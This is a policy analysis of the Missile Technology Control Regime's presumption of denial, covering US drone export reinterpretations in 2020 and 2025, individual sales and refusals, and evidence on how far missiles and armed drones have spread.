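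Lewis considers BrahMos compliant with the MTCR but easy to modify for a longer range. A Russian general, Anatoly Mazurkevich, told an Indian news agency that Moscow was "not keen" on selling the missile to third countries because a buyer could extend its range and threaten India or other friends of Russia. For a time, Moscow was therefore reluctant to export a missile to which the strong presumption of denial did not apply. That reluctance did not last in India, which delivered its first BrahMos missiles to the Philippines in April 2024.

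Designing a missile to stay just under the MTCR threshold may be partly evasion, but it can also reduce the threat. A missile that really can fly only 290 km threatens fewer cities than one that flies 500 km, and GEC-Marconi offered its customer a less capable weapon because of the MTCR. However, the limit may not last after delivery. British officials seem to have had that problem in mind when they rejected GEC-Marconi's first design. A government that looks only at the advertised range will overlook this risk.

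### Refusals

Before 2020 the United States turned down most foreign requests for its largest drones. A news report reposted by SD Québec (2021) describes a "blanket denial" of most countries' requests for Category I systems, and Kimball mentions countries in the Middle East and Southeast Asia. Air Force Times' *How Washington's drone policy is catching up to reality* refers to "repeated rejections" of requests from the Middle East and names Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Egypt and Iraq among the American partners there that bought Chinese drones instead. Public accounts like these rarely give the date of a request, the model requested or the reason for the refusal.

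The MTCR does not explain every refusal. In November 2020 the Pentagon notified the Senate of a proposed $2.97 billion sale to the Emirates (Congressional Record, 2020). The public announcement described the sale as up to 18 MQ-9B drones. Nearly five years later, Reuters (2025) still listed the Emirates among the countries that had struggled to acquire the best American drones. The strong presumption of denial had not applied to drones of the MQ-9B's speed since July 2020, so something else must have held up the sale. The United States did approve eight MQ-9Bs for Qatar in March 2025.

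Ukraine is a similar case. Karako blames MTCR restrictions for Ukraine flying Turkish rather than American drones when Russia invaded in February 2022. But by then the United States had been treating slow drones as Category II for a year and a half. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* quotes Reuters giving a different reason, that Washington had held back large drones for fear that Russia would capture the technology. A government can refuse on those grounds under either a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. The presumption may still have had an after-effect, if years of expecting refusal discouraged Ukraine from asking earlier.

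A government can also block another country's missile sale by refusing to export a component. In February 2018 the French newspaper *La Tribune* reported, according to EurAsian Times, that an American refusal had stalled a sale of 12 French Rafale fighters to Egypt. France had approved SCALP missiles, its version of Storm Shadow, to go with the aircraft, but the missiles needed an American component that the United States would not export. Egypt was reluctant to take the fighters without the missiles. The report doesn't attribute the refusal to the MTCR, but it shows that a government's "sole and sovereign judgement" gives it less control over a sale when another government controls a part. For the same reason, Israel could not sell Arrow 3 to Germany on its own authority.

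The United States has also persuaded other suppliers to refuse. In the early 1990s Russia, which had not yet joined the regime, agreed to sell India cryogenic rocket engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and the technology to make them. The engines were for a space launcher, and Russia and India argued that they took so long to prepare that they would be useless in a missile, but they were powerful enough to fall under Category I. Washington imposed sanctions in 1992, and the following year Russia agreed to deliver finished engines but withhold the production technology. This compromise resembles the Guidelines' ban on exporting production facilities.

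GAO counted at least 14 cases in which American diplomats had approached foreign governments about actual or proposed transfers of cruise missile or drone technology. The diplomats stopped the transfer in five cases, failed in two and claimed partial success in one. In the other six, the outcome was unknown or the effort was still under way. Nine of the cases involved items on the MTCR list, and in six of those the diplomats had approached the government of an MTCR Partner.

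### How much of the record is hidden

In July 1996 a British member of parliament asked whether officials had reviewed a guided missile for the Emirates against the MTCR, and what they had concluded. The defence minister replied that it was "not normal practice to reveal advice on individual export licence applications" (Hansard, 1996). He said officials reviewed all missile applications against Britain's MTCR obligations. He also declined to say whether anyone had asked to resell the missiles, because the matter was commercially confidential.

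The Partners themselves have not always known much more. In 2002, before the Partners had their ePOC database, GAO warned that they might not be sharing complete and timely information even about refusals.

The publicly known cases are therefore an unrepresentative sample. Some became public because allies quarrelled, as over Black Shaheen, and others because of a photograph or a leaked cable. A quiet approval that no other Partner objected to, or a refusal that the buyer was too embarrassed to mention, would probably leave no public trace. American sales are also over-represented, because US law requires the government to notify Congress of large ones. The United States has five of the eight rows in the table and Russia has none, but that could reflect differences in openness as much as in willingness to export.

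## How drones were moved out of the presumption

A government that approves a Category I export as an exception needs a reason for that particular sale. In July 2020 the United States removed this requirement for most large drones. It kept them in Category I of the Annex but told officials to review any drone slower than 800 km/h as if it belonged to Category II. In September 2025 the State Department went further and began reviewing drones much as it reviews fighter aircraft, which the MTCR doesn't cover.

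### Talks with the other Partners

The Annex lists reconnaissance drones alongside cruise missiles. A Reaper drone that circles over a border for hours therefore faced the same presumption of denial as a missile that flies once and explodes. American officials began trying to separate the two in 2017, when they presented a white paper at the Partners' plenary meeting, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March 2018 they proposed to the Partners' technical experts that drones below a certain maximum speed, and their parts, receive Category II treatment. The proposal included a method for measuring that speed and a definition of "cruise missile", presumably to stop anyone from passing off a slow missile as a drone.

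A State Department official who described the proposal to the Congressional Research Service in December 2018 didn't give the speed limit. Christopher Ford's 2020 paper on New Paradigms Forum gives it as 800 km/h. By Ford's count, the Partners discussed the proposal at five meetings of technical experts, two plenaries and two other formal meetings. As concessions, the United States lowered the limit to 700 km/h and excluded drones specially designed for stealth. It put a revised version to the plenary in Auckland in October 2019, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), but the Partners still didn't agree.

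Ford writes that many Partners supported the proposal and blames "foot-dragging by some". His example of a country that could block a sensible reform is "a bellicose geopolitical revisionist", probably Russia. But Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy* reports that close allies had explicitly asked Washington not to reinterpret the regime alone. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that opposition among the closest allies was "great and widespread". Stohl criticized the reinterpretation, but her account is compatible with Ford's, since an ally could support amending the regime by consensus and still object to one member reinterpreting it alone.

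On 24 July 2020 the United States acted without the other Partners' agreement, and they lost the concessions they had won in the talks. The American policy returned to a speed threshold of 800 km/h, and the Commerce Department's version has no exclusion for stealth drones.

### Why speed

Officials needed a feature other than payload and range to separate surveillance drones from missiles, because large drones and large cruise missiles both exceed 500 kg and 300 km. Most large surveillance drones are slower than cruise missiles. Ford explains that a limit of 800 km/h covers a wide range of drones used for surveillance, counterterrorism and border security. The limit is below the speed of known cruise missiles, and it excludes hypersonic vehicles and most unmanned combat aircraft.

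Speed also has practical advantages as a criterion. Airworthiness standards already require designers to establish a speed that an aircraft must never exceed, and the American proposal used that figure, measured in still air. An owner can increase an aircraft's range by carrying fuel instead of cargo, but has no similarly easy way to raise its speed limit.

Ford's reason for returning to 800 km/h is less convincing. He writes that the 700 km/h compromise was meant to leave a wider gap below the speed of cruise missiles, and that the gap was unnecessary in the national policy because that policy didn't apply to cruise missiles. But the March 2018 proposal didn't apply to them either. The gap would have helped guard against a government calling its cruise missile a drone, and that risk remained after the talks failed.

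It is also unclear how closely a drone's speed relates to the danger it poses. The Congressional Research Service notes that experts widely regard faster delivery vehicles as more effective, but finds the effect of a speed limit on the spread of weapons of mass destruction uncertain. A slow drone is easier to shoot down, so a government with only a few nuclear warheads would probably not want to risk one on a Reaper. That is less reassuring if the target has weak air defences, and even less so for chemical and biological weapons, which some observers fear governments or terrorists could spread by drone. In reports published in 2014 and 2018, RAND, an American research organisation, played down a different risk, that hostile actors would convert drones into cruise missiles.

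### How the reclassification works

Suppose an American company wants to export a civilian cargo drone that can carry 600 kg for 1,000 km at a top speed of 400 km/h. Since January 2021 an official at the Commerce Department has handled such an application as follows:

1. The drone is still on the control list as a missile technology item, so the company still needs a licence for most destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *UAV Policy Update* stresses that only the review changed.
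2. The official checks the top speed. At 800 km/h or more, the old default would apply.
3. The official asks whether the buyer intends the drone to deliver weapons of mass destruction, or might divert it to that use. If so, the strong presumption of denial returns.
4. Otherwise the official decides case by case, and also considers whether the drone would support military activities contrary to American national security.

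The third step is stricter than the MTCR Guidelines in one respect. The Guidelines switch to a presumption of denial when a government judges that an item is intended for such weapons, while the American rule requires only a risk of diversion.

The same looser review applies to missile-related parts for these drones, including parts for foreign companies' drones. An American company that supplies flight computers to a European drone maker could benefit even if no American drones were sold.

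The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule to bring only about 20 more applications a year. It reasoned that the old default had deterred some exporters, but few American civilian drones were capable enough to be affected. The larger market was for military drones, which the State Department licenses. The change there came from the president's decision of July 2020. The Biden administration kept the policy.

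Cruise missiles, hypersonic vehicles and advanced unmanned combat aircraft stayed under the presumption. Ford adds that the United States would continue to refuse to export production facilities for complete Category I drones, or the technology to develop or produce such drones. The Commerce rule seems to conflict with the promise about technology. Its note covers missile-related "items" for the "development" and "production" of slower drones, and the department's regulations define "items" to include technology. On a literal reading, a company that applied to export production drawings for the cargo drone would get case-by-case review. Officials could still refuse every such application, and perhaps they do, but the regulation doesn't require them to.

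### Borrowing the rules for fighter aircraft

On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. Stone and Catchpole report in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* that Secretary of State Marco Rubio approved the change. According to Arms Control Today, the department had told congressional committees on 3 September that the change would help officials decide on foreign requests more efficiently and open new markets.

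The two policies have similar aims but work differently:

| | July 2020 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Drones covered | Category I drones slower than 800 km/h | Apparently all military drones |
| Model for the review | Category II missile items | Manned fighter aircraft |
| Is the model part of the MTCR? | Yes | No |
| Department | State and Commerce | State |

In 2020 officials moved a drone from one MTCR category to the other, but a reviewer still had to weigh the regime's factors and obtain its assurances. The MTCR has no category for fighters, so comparing a drone to a fighter takes it out of the regime's structure. The State Department reviews it under the Conventional Arms Transfer Policy, the general American policy on selling weapons. The department says this policy "accounts for nonproliferation factors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Shift in Drone Export Policy to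 'Open New Markets,' State Department Says*.

That review can still end in a refusal. Tom Karako, in CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), points out that fighter sales come with restrictions related to human rights, technology protection and security. He calls the 2020 policy a "halfway house" and reads the new one as treating every drone as an aircraft, whatever its speed. Export Compliance Daily describes it as covering "certain advanced" drones, and the announcement allowed both readings. Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy wrote in *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* (2025) that it wasn't yet clear whether the government would add principles on which drones it would export and to whom.

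The Commerce Department's regulation kept the 800 km/h limit, at least until the April 2026 edition. If Karako is right, the odd result is that Commerce would apply a policy of denial to a civilian cargo drone that flew at 850 km/h, while the State Department would review an armed drone of the same speed as if it were a fighter jet.

Dropping the speed limit also makes the definition of a drone more important. Under the 2020 policy, a cruise missile described as a drone would usually have failed the speed test. Without that test, officials have to rely on a definition to distinguish the two, which can be difficult because some drones dive into their targets and explode, and the Annex puts both in one entry. The American proposal of 2018 would have given the Partners a common definition of a cruise missile, but they never adopted it.

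### The case for treating drones differently

Supporters of the change argue that the threshold is out of date. Since the 1980s, governments and companies have found many uses for large drones unrelated to delivering nuclear weapons. Ford thinks a regime risks "shattering" if it can't adapt to this change.

They also argue that refusing a sale doesn't stop the buyer from getting a drone. Saudi Arabia, for example, bought Chinese CH-4 and Wing Loong II drones and Turkish Akincis, according to Army Recognition's *General Atomics confirms talks with Saudi Arabia*. Ford considers this a loss for nonproliferation as well as for American industry, because suppliers outside the regime pay less attention to where their drones end up, while a buyer who takes a Reaper at least accepts American conditions.

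This argument fits China well but not Turkey, which is an MTCR Partner and has made the same commitments as the United States. If the Akinci meets the Category I threshold, as its size suggests, the United States lost that sale to a Partner with a looser view of the presumption, not to a country that had never accepted it. American officials could have raised this with Turkey within the regime, or taken it as proof that the presumption had already weakened. The second option understandably appealed to them more.

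Stohl doubted that the change would lead to many sales. She told a reporter in 2020 that Chinese and Israeli companies already dominated the market, and that demand was moving towards smaller drones, which the Category I presumption had never covered (quoted in Kimball).

The comparison with fighters is perhaps the best argument for the 2025 policy. A fighter can carry more than a Reaper, fly much faster and return for another load, yet the MTCR has never restricted fighters. *F-35 Sale To Saudi Arabia Approved By State Department* (Altman, 2026) reported on 17 September 2026 that the department had approved a proposed $24 billion sale of these stealth fighters. It would be strange to trust Saudi Arabia with an F-35 and presume that it shouldn't have a Reaper. But this anomaly is as old as the regime, whose founders left out manned aircraft and included reconnaissance drones. A government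 that objects to it is therefore objecting to the original bargain, and its objection has little to do with new technology.

### Objections to acting alone

Some critics objected to the likely buyers. Senator Bob Menendez, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called the 2020 decision "reckless" and said it would put deadly weapons in the hands of human rights abusers. This is a serious complaint, but the MTCR was not designed to address it, and none of the six factors in its Guidelines mentions human rights.

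In February 2018, Vann Van Diepen warned that if drones were moved out of the presumption, conventionally armed missiles could be next. The case for drones rests on their conventional military uses, and he noted that missiles also had an "increasing role in conventional military operations," so it is hard to accept that argument for drones but not for missiles.

Van Diepen expected each relaxation to lead to the next, and this has partly happened. The Partners haven't relaxed their controls on missiles, but the United States has, through the January 2025 memorandum on exports to favoured countries. Officials now describe the American changes as a single programme, and the State Department presented the drone policy of September 2025 as complementing that memorandum and advancing the reforms of 2020. This doesn't prove that the drone decision caused the later ones. The war in Ukraine and competition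 with China would have pushed American policy in the same direction, and Karako would want missiles for allies even if drones hadn't come first.

Other critics worried that if one Partner could decide that an inconvenient part of the Annex no longer applied, the rest could too, and each would choose the part that was inconvenient for its own industry. But the White House said that it looked forward to all the Partners adopting the standard. R. Clarke Cooper, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms sales, told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that he encouraged non-members such as China to "do the same". He may have meant only that China should publish its rules, as the United States had just done.

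Inviting other governments to copy one rule is less dangerous than letting them reinterpret the regime's rules generally. But those governments could also see how Washington had arrived at its rule. Russia, for example, could apply the same method to space launchers, and the United States would be badly placed to object.

### Does "national discretion" cover it?

The White House based the 2020 decision on American "national discretion", and Ford called it consistent with the letter and spirit of the Guidelines. In his view, if a government may overcome the presumption for one slow drone, it may also announce in advance which reasons it will accept.

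This would be persuasive if the United States had kept the other conditions for a Category I approval. It kept only some of them, judging by Ford's own description of the policy:

| The Guidelines on Category I | The 2020 policy on slower drones |
|---|---|
| Strong presumption of denial | Each proposal on its merits |
| Approval only on rare occasions | No limit on the number |
| Binding undertakings from the recipient's government | "Appropriate" certifications about the end use and end user |
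| Supplier takes all necessary steps to ensure the stated use | Monitoring "wherever appropriate" |
| No transfer of production facilities | Unchanged |

In practice, American officials may obtain binding undertakings for every large drone they sell, and military sales usually involve an agreement between governments, but the policy doesn't commit them to doing so. A government that reviews a whole class of exports without a default also can't claim to approve them only on rare occasions, unless it receives very few applications.

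National discretion therefore covers any single drone sale that the United States can justify, but not the reclassification. The Partners decide by consensus what belongs in each category, and American diplomats spent more than two years asking them to change the treatment of slower drones. The diplomats would hardly have done so if the Guidelines had plainly allowed each government to make the change alone. Ford answers that agreement would have been better for the regime but wasn't necessary. He is right about the sales, which nobody could have stopped, but his answer is much weaker as a defense of the claim that the United States was applying the Guidelines as written.

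The 2025 policy is harder to defend on this ground because the Annex lists drones by name and the regime excludes only aircraft with a pilot. The State Department can choose how it reviews drone sales, but a procedure with no presumption of denial for Category I drones departs from the Guidelines. For the same reason, Stone and Catchpole say the policy allows the United States to "sidestep" the MTCR. The department maintains that the regime "remains an important component" of national security policy.

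Neither policy is illegal, because the Guidelines are a political commitment. In July 2025, three senators introduced the LEAD Act, which would write the drone change into American law. If Congress passed it, a later president couldn't restore the presumption by announcing a new policy.

### The line that the Commerce Department kept

The Commerce Department kept using the MTCR threshold while the State Department was moving away from it. In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to speed up exports of civilian drones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule of January 2026, *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), made two main changes. It allowed exporters to send drones that fly for less than an hour to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement without a licence. It also allowed them to send certain long-range cargo drones and crop-spraying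 drones to close partners under a "licence exception", which replaces the individual licence with notification and reporting requirements.

The exception was new for drones on the missile technology list, but it kept the old threshold. A drone that can carry 500 kg over 300 km isn't eligible, regardless of its speed or how friendly the buyer is. The bureau expected the rule to save exporters about 30 licence applications a year.

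A final rule followed on 13 August 2026. It raised the flight time below which most drones escape the stricter controls to three hours, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls*, and extended the exception to some drones with military features. Again it left out those that meet the 500 kg and 300 km line. Putting the rules together, an American company that wants to export an ordinary civilian drone to a close ally such as Germany now faces roughly this ladder:

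| Drone | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Flies for less than 3 hours and less than 300 km | Usually no licence |
| Flies 300 km or more, but can't carry 500 kg that far | Licence exception, with notification and reporting |
| Carries 500 kg over 300 km, slower than 800 km/h | Licence, with case-by-case review |
| Carries 500 kg over 300 km, at 800 km/h or faster | Licence, with a policy of denial |

Drones with certain sensitive cameras, lasers or navigation equipment face stricter rules because the bureau feared that an adversary might buy a cheap drone just to remove those parts.

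The Annex threshold still determines whether a civilian exporter needs to apply, though it no longer determines the outcome of applications for slower drones. The department evidently still found a threshold from the 1980s useful for sorting drones in 2026, which somewhat weakens the claim that technology has made it obsolete. The United States has mainly abandoned the presumption of denial attached to the threshold.

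### Sales since the change

The first large test came quickly, when the Trump administration proposed in November 2020 to sell MQ-9Bs to the United Arab Emirates. Al-Monitor's *Intel* (2020) reports that the administration informally notified Congress of the sale a week after doing the same for F-35s. But the Emirates were still struggling to obtain the best American drones in 2025.

In March 2025 the State Department approved the sale of eight MQ-9Bs to Qatar, with 110 Hellfire missiles and 300 bombs, for $1.96 billion in all, according to Shephard Media's *US approves possible $1.96 billion MQ-9B drone sale for Qatar*. The approval came six months before the fighter comparison, so the 2020 policy was enough to allow the sale of armed MQ-9Bs to a Gulf state outside the regime.

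The best-known claim about the 2025 policy is Stone and Catchpole's report that it "unlocks" the sale of more than 100 MQ-9s to Saudi Arabia. But the MQ-9 is slow enough that the presumption of denial had stopped applying to it in American reviews five years earlier, so the new policy can't have removed that presumption. It may instead have removed some remaining procedure at the State Department, or signalled to officials that their superiors wanted the sale.

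The reported size of the proposed Saudi purchase has varied. In May 2025 a spokesman for General Atomics, which makes the drones, told Breaking Defense (2025) that a package under discussion could include as many as 200 aircraft. Stone and Catchpole describe a Saudi request for more than 100. Army Recognition later reported talks on up to 130 MQ-9Bs and an unspecified number of Gambits, a newer family of combat drones. As of early October 2026, no formal notice to Congress of a Saudi MQ-9 sale seems to have become public. Since the F-35 sale was approved in September, a review modelled on the one for fighters can hardly be the main obstacle. Price, delivery dates or Saudi Arabia's existing fleet of Turkish and Chinese drones may matter more.

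A proposal in the Emirates could test the limit on production. In January 2026 General Atomics and Calidus, an Emirati company, signed a memorandum of understanding on producing MQ-9Bs and Gambits there. Zawya's *GA-ASI, Calidus sign deal to produce MQ-9B, combat aircraft in UAE* (2026) lists airframe manufacturing, final assembly and testing among the areas of cooperation. The memorandum is only a framework for possible work, and the companies would still need American permission. If the MQ-9B counts as Category I, the Guidelines ban the transfer of a facility to produce it, and Ford promised in 2020 that the United States would keep refusing such transfers. Manufacturing the airframe in Abu Dhabi would come closer to a banned transfer than assembling American-made parts there, which might not count as one.

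No other Partner seems to have announced an 800 km/h rule in the six years since the White House invited them all to adopt it. Some may have objected to the method, and those without a large drone to sell had little reason to adopt the rule. A Partner that wanted the same freedom could also approve individual sales under its own reading of the Guidelines, without announcing a rule. Turkey's sale of Akincis to Saudi Arabia may be an example.

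## What the presumption did to the spread of missiles and drones

Tom Karako wants to reverse the presumption of denial for close allies, but he writes in the CSIS paper that it did "tremendous good", and that Scud-like missile programmes shrank or ended in countries from Iraq to Brazil. He also argues that American controls spurred the drone and missile industries of Turkey, South Korea and Israel, and opened the market to China.

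Both claims are hard to test, because suppliers rarely relied on the presumption alone. A country that wanted a long-range missile in 1990 also faced case-by-case controls on machine tools and materials, the threat of American sanctions, and diplomats who offered aid or better relations if it gave up its programme. If it then cancelled the programme, any of these might have been the deciding factor.

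### What outsiders can count

To measure the presumption's effect directly, researchers would need to know who asked for Category I items, whom suppliers refused, and what the refused buyers did next. Most refusals are secret and many would-be buyers never ask, so researchers instead measure how far the weapons spread by counting what they can observe, such as missiles in arsenals or announced drone sales. They can't tell from those counts how far the weapons would have spread without the presumption.

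A refusal also matters less if the buyer can go elsewhere. Suppose k other suppliers could provide something equivalent, and each would agree to sell with probability s, independently of the rest. The buyer then ends up with nothing with probability (1 − s)^k. If s is 0.3, that probability is 70 percent with one other supplier, 49 percent with two and 17 percent with five. These numbers are invented, and real suppliers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. But the example illustrates why the same default could work well for one technology and badly for another.

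Ballistic missiles were closer to the first case. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fighting Proliferation*, North Korea was the only major missile exporter in the mid-1990s that did not adhere to the MTCR's principles. Drones moved towards the last case after 2010, as China, Turkey and Iran joined Israel and the United States in the market. The formula does not account for countries that build the weapon themselves, as several did with missiles.

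### Programmes that ended

The regime's best-known success is against Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq, helped by European companies. The three countries needed subsystems, materials and expertise rather than a finished missile. Some of these fell under the presumption and others under Category II review.

Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, who advised two United Nations panels on missiles, assesses the case in Arms Control Today's *Looking Back*, written 20 years after the regime began. He accepts that the technology embargo contributed to Argentina's decision to withdraw, but thinks domestic political change and a calmer region mattered at least as much. Egypt had made peace with Israel and was receiving about $2 billion a year in American aid. Iraq left to pursue its own missiles, and it took a war and years of UN inspections to dismantle that programme.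 So only Argentina's withdrawal looks much like a success for export controls.

Negotiators seem to have used the prospect of better treatment to bargain with Brazil and South Africa. Karp, in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, a review of the regime's first 25 years, writes that Brazil joined in 1995 after winning access to American technical help for its space launcher. The United States would support South Africa's membership only if it ended satellite launcher programmes that could serve military purposes, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*. The presumption may have contributed indirectly, because an offer of rocket technology is worth more to a country that would normally be unable to get it.

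Karp lists seven countries that gave up long-range missiles, including Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and South Korea, and says that none did so because its programme was technically unsupportable. Several went on developing space launchers. If he is right, these governments could have continued but chose not to, which counts against explaining their decisions by denial alone. Karp attributes the choice to a growing expectation that responsible countries don't spread or seek such missiles, and to the decline of wars between states. Refusing exports of the most capable missiles by default probably helped to create that expectation, but nobody has found a way to separate its effect from that of other causes.

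### Studies of missile proliferation

Scholars have mostly either traced the history of individual countries or counted missiles. The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry took the first approach in his book *Containing Missile Proliferation*, which has chapters on particular countries' programmes. In *Beyond the MTCR* (2003), he concluded that the regime might temporarily reduce a state's determination to build ballistic missiles but couldn't prevent it from eventually building them. In the University of Cincinnati's *Q&A* (2005), he said that Iran's and North Korea's programmes were already far too advanced for technology denial to halt.

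*Two Treaties to Contain Missile Proliferation* (Graham and Mistry, 2006) lists five countries outside the regime that had built and tested intermediate-range missiles: Israel, India, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan. Iran's Shehab-3 and Pakistan's Ghauri were both based on North Korea's Nodong, which flies about 1,000 km. One supplier that had made no promise to the Partners was therefore enough to help two other countries build missiles of this range.

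Other counts look more favourable to the regime. Knox (2017) compiled a dataset of every country's ballistic missiles as of May 2017, compared their spread over time and by region, and concluded that the regime had slowed it. Karp counts roughly a dozen countries that were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s, and only four in 2012. But the Cold War ended soon after the regime began, and many governments lost both their reason to want long-range missiles and a superpower willing to supply them. Neither comparison can separate the effect of that change from the effect of export controls.

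Knox finds that missiles spread more slowly, and Mistry finds that determined countries got them anyway. Both can be true, so the studies disagree less than their tone suggests. The five countries on Graham and Mistry's list had dangerous neighbours or powerful enemies, so they were the least likely to give up after a refusal.

Sidhu goes further and argues that the regime may have helped some of these programmes by reviving waning support for them at home. Some of the countries then became suppliers themselves. India, for example, officially justified part of its missile programme as a way to reduce its vulnerability to foreign embargoes. Sidhu's argument is plausible for India, but a government that wanted missiles for other reasons would also find embargoes a convenient argument, so the official justification is weak evidence of the motive.

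### Missiles that the Partners didn't sell

The presumption's effect should be clearest in sales of complete missiles, because it is the part of the Guidelines that applies most directly to them. Partners have made few such sales. Apart from the cruise missiles and long-standing arrangements described earlier, the large exports after 1987 came mainly from outside the regime. China shipped CSS-2 missiles to Saudi Arabia in 1988 and M-11s to Pakistan in the early 1990s, and North Korea supplied Iran and Pakistan. By 2012, Karp wrote, neither China nor Russia appeared to be selling complete large ballistic missiles, which left North Korea and, to a lesser degree, Iran as the remaining sellers.

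This contrast between Partners and outsiders is the best evidence that the presumption worked, though it has two problems. Governments that wanted to sell missiles had a reason not to join, so some of the difference existed before anyone applied the Guidelines. Western governments had also been fairly cautious before 1987. According to CSIS, Henry Kissinger was willing to offer Israel intermediate-range Pershing missiles in return for a peace agreement with Egypt, but the United States supplied the less capable Lance instead.

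Demand for missiles also fell. Pollack (2011), a review of policies against missile proliferation, credits export-control diplomacy with reducing supply and also finds that pressure on importing countries was effective. Karp cites Pollack's research on North Korea, whose missile exports had dropped sharply since the early 1990s, mainly because it had fewer buyers. The presumption of denial, which other countries observed, can't explain much of that drop.

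The spread of the Scud missile counts as a failure of the regime only if the regime was meant to stem it, and sources disagree about that. Karako says governments designed the regime for that purpose, while Karp says the negotiators had given up on it before 1987 and wrote the rules to avoid confronting the problem. A Scud-B can carry more than 500 kg to about 300 km, so the presumption covers it on paper, but its main seller, the Soviet Union, never joined the regime. According to Graham and Mistry, more than 25 countries had short-range ballistic missiles by 2006, and most of those countries had 300 km types such as the Scud-B.

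The presumption did less to limit the spread of cruise missiles. Karp writes that the barriers declined as the technology became simpler and leading Partners made the missiles respectable by using them. The sales of Black Shaheen and Storm Shadow to the Gulf fit this account, because Partners stretched the rule for a weapon they regarded as a normal part of an air force.

The evidence on ballistic missiles suggests that the presumption helped keep Partners from selling complete systems, and that export controls as a whole delayed some programmes and made others easier to abandon. It doesn't show that the presumption alone caused any cancellation, and it gives strong reasons to doubt that refusing exports can permanently stop a determined country.

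### South Korea's missile limits

South Korea's experience shows what can happen when a numerical limit meets strong demand from an ally. In 1979 it promised the United States not to build ballistic missiles with a range above 180 km, in return for American missile technology. This was a bilateral limit on what South Korea could build, older than the MTCR, and not a presumption about exports. But from 2001 it used the same two numbers as Category I, and the two governments relaxed it in steps:

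| Year | Maximum range | Maximum payload |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg at full range, more at shorter ranges |
| 2017 | 800 km | No limit |
| 2021 | No limit | No limit |

The change in 2001 was part of the deal that brought South Korea into the MTCR. Karp writes that South Korea joined only after winning assurances that it could proceed with missiles within the regime's thresholds and with larger space launchers. He defends such deals as the way the regime grew. The later changes followed North Korean nuclear and missile tests, which the limit on South Korea could not prevent.

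The limit did keep South Korea's ballistic missiles at or below the Category I range for 33 years. But South Korea also put its effort into weapons that the limit restricted less, and Sidhu notes that after dropping its ballistic missile programme it began a potent cruise missile programme. By the time the United States agreed to remove the limit, it constrained a US ally much more than the country threatening that ally.

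With the United States discouraging newer space launchers, South Korea turned to Russia for the first stage of Naro-1, a rocket that failed in 2009 and 2010 and reached orbit in January 2013. A stage of that size is a Category I item. Russia supplied the stage fully built and guarded the technology inside, much as it had agreed to do with cryogenic engines for India. South Korea then developed its own engines for a larger launcher, Nuri, which reached orbit in June 2022.

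Russia clearly replaced the United States as the supplier here, but Russia was also a Partner and had accepted the same Guidelines. The United States lost some influence over the programme, and probably some business, because of its reluctance. It is less clear whether that reluctance made the spread of missile technology worse, since Russia seems to have withheld the know-how that Partners were most concerned about.

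### Who sold armed drones

*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) reports that only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought them from China, while the United States exported armed drones only to France in that period. Nine of China's 11 customers were not democracies when they made their first purchase.

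In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) used yearly data from 1994 to 2019 to test which characteristics of countries were associated with pursuing and obtaining armed drones. From 1994 to 2010, being a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones, a change the researchers attribute to China's arrival as an exporter. They also found that countries seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones.

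The timing fits the explanation well, but China might have entered the market whatever the United States did. The Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) describes a strong domestic drone industry that Chinese military policy had encouraged, and such an industry would have looked for customers abroad anyway.

Turkey later overtook China. The CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), compiled at a Washington think tank, covers 633 transfers of military drones from 1995 to September 2023. It counts 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States since 2018, to 40 countries. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent. The news service JNS gives totals from the dataset for the whole period in *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales study finds*. Subtracting one set of figures from the other gives a rough picture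 of when each country made its sales:

| Supplier | Armed drone transfers, 1995–2023 | Since 2018 | Before 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 47 | About 45 | About 2 |
| China | 34 | About 18 | About 16 |
| United States | 12 | About 6 | About 6 |

The two sets may define a sale slightly differently, so the last column is only an estimate. Each entry is one deal, whatever its size. A Bloomberg article excerpted in the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* uses SIPRI data to count individual aircraft instead, and reports that China delivered 220 drones to 16 countries in about a decade.

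Israel doesn't fit the claim that American controls created new competitors, because it was already a leading drone exporter well before China's sales took off. According to a 2017 report quoted in E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment*, Israel accounted for over 60 percent of international transfers of military drones, including unarmed ones, in the previous three decades. It may still have gained some customers because of American refusals.

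### Did American refusals cause Chinese sales?

CNAS states that American adherence to the MTCR "has given rise to competition from China and Turkey". The Mitchell Institute (2020), which argued for looser rules a month before Washington adopted them, also wrote that China was exploiting American adherence. Neither compares what happened with what buyers would have done if the United States had been willing to sell.

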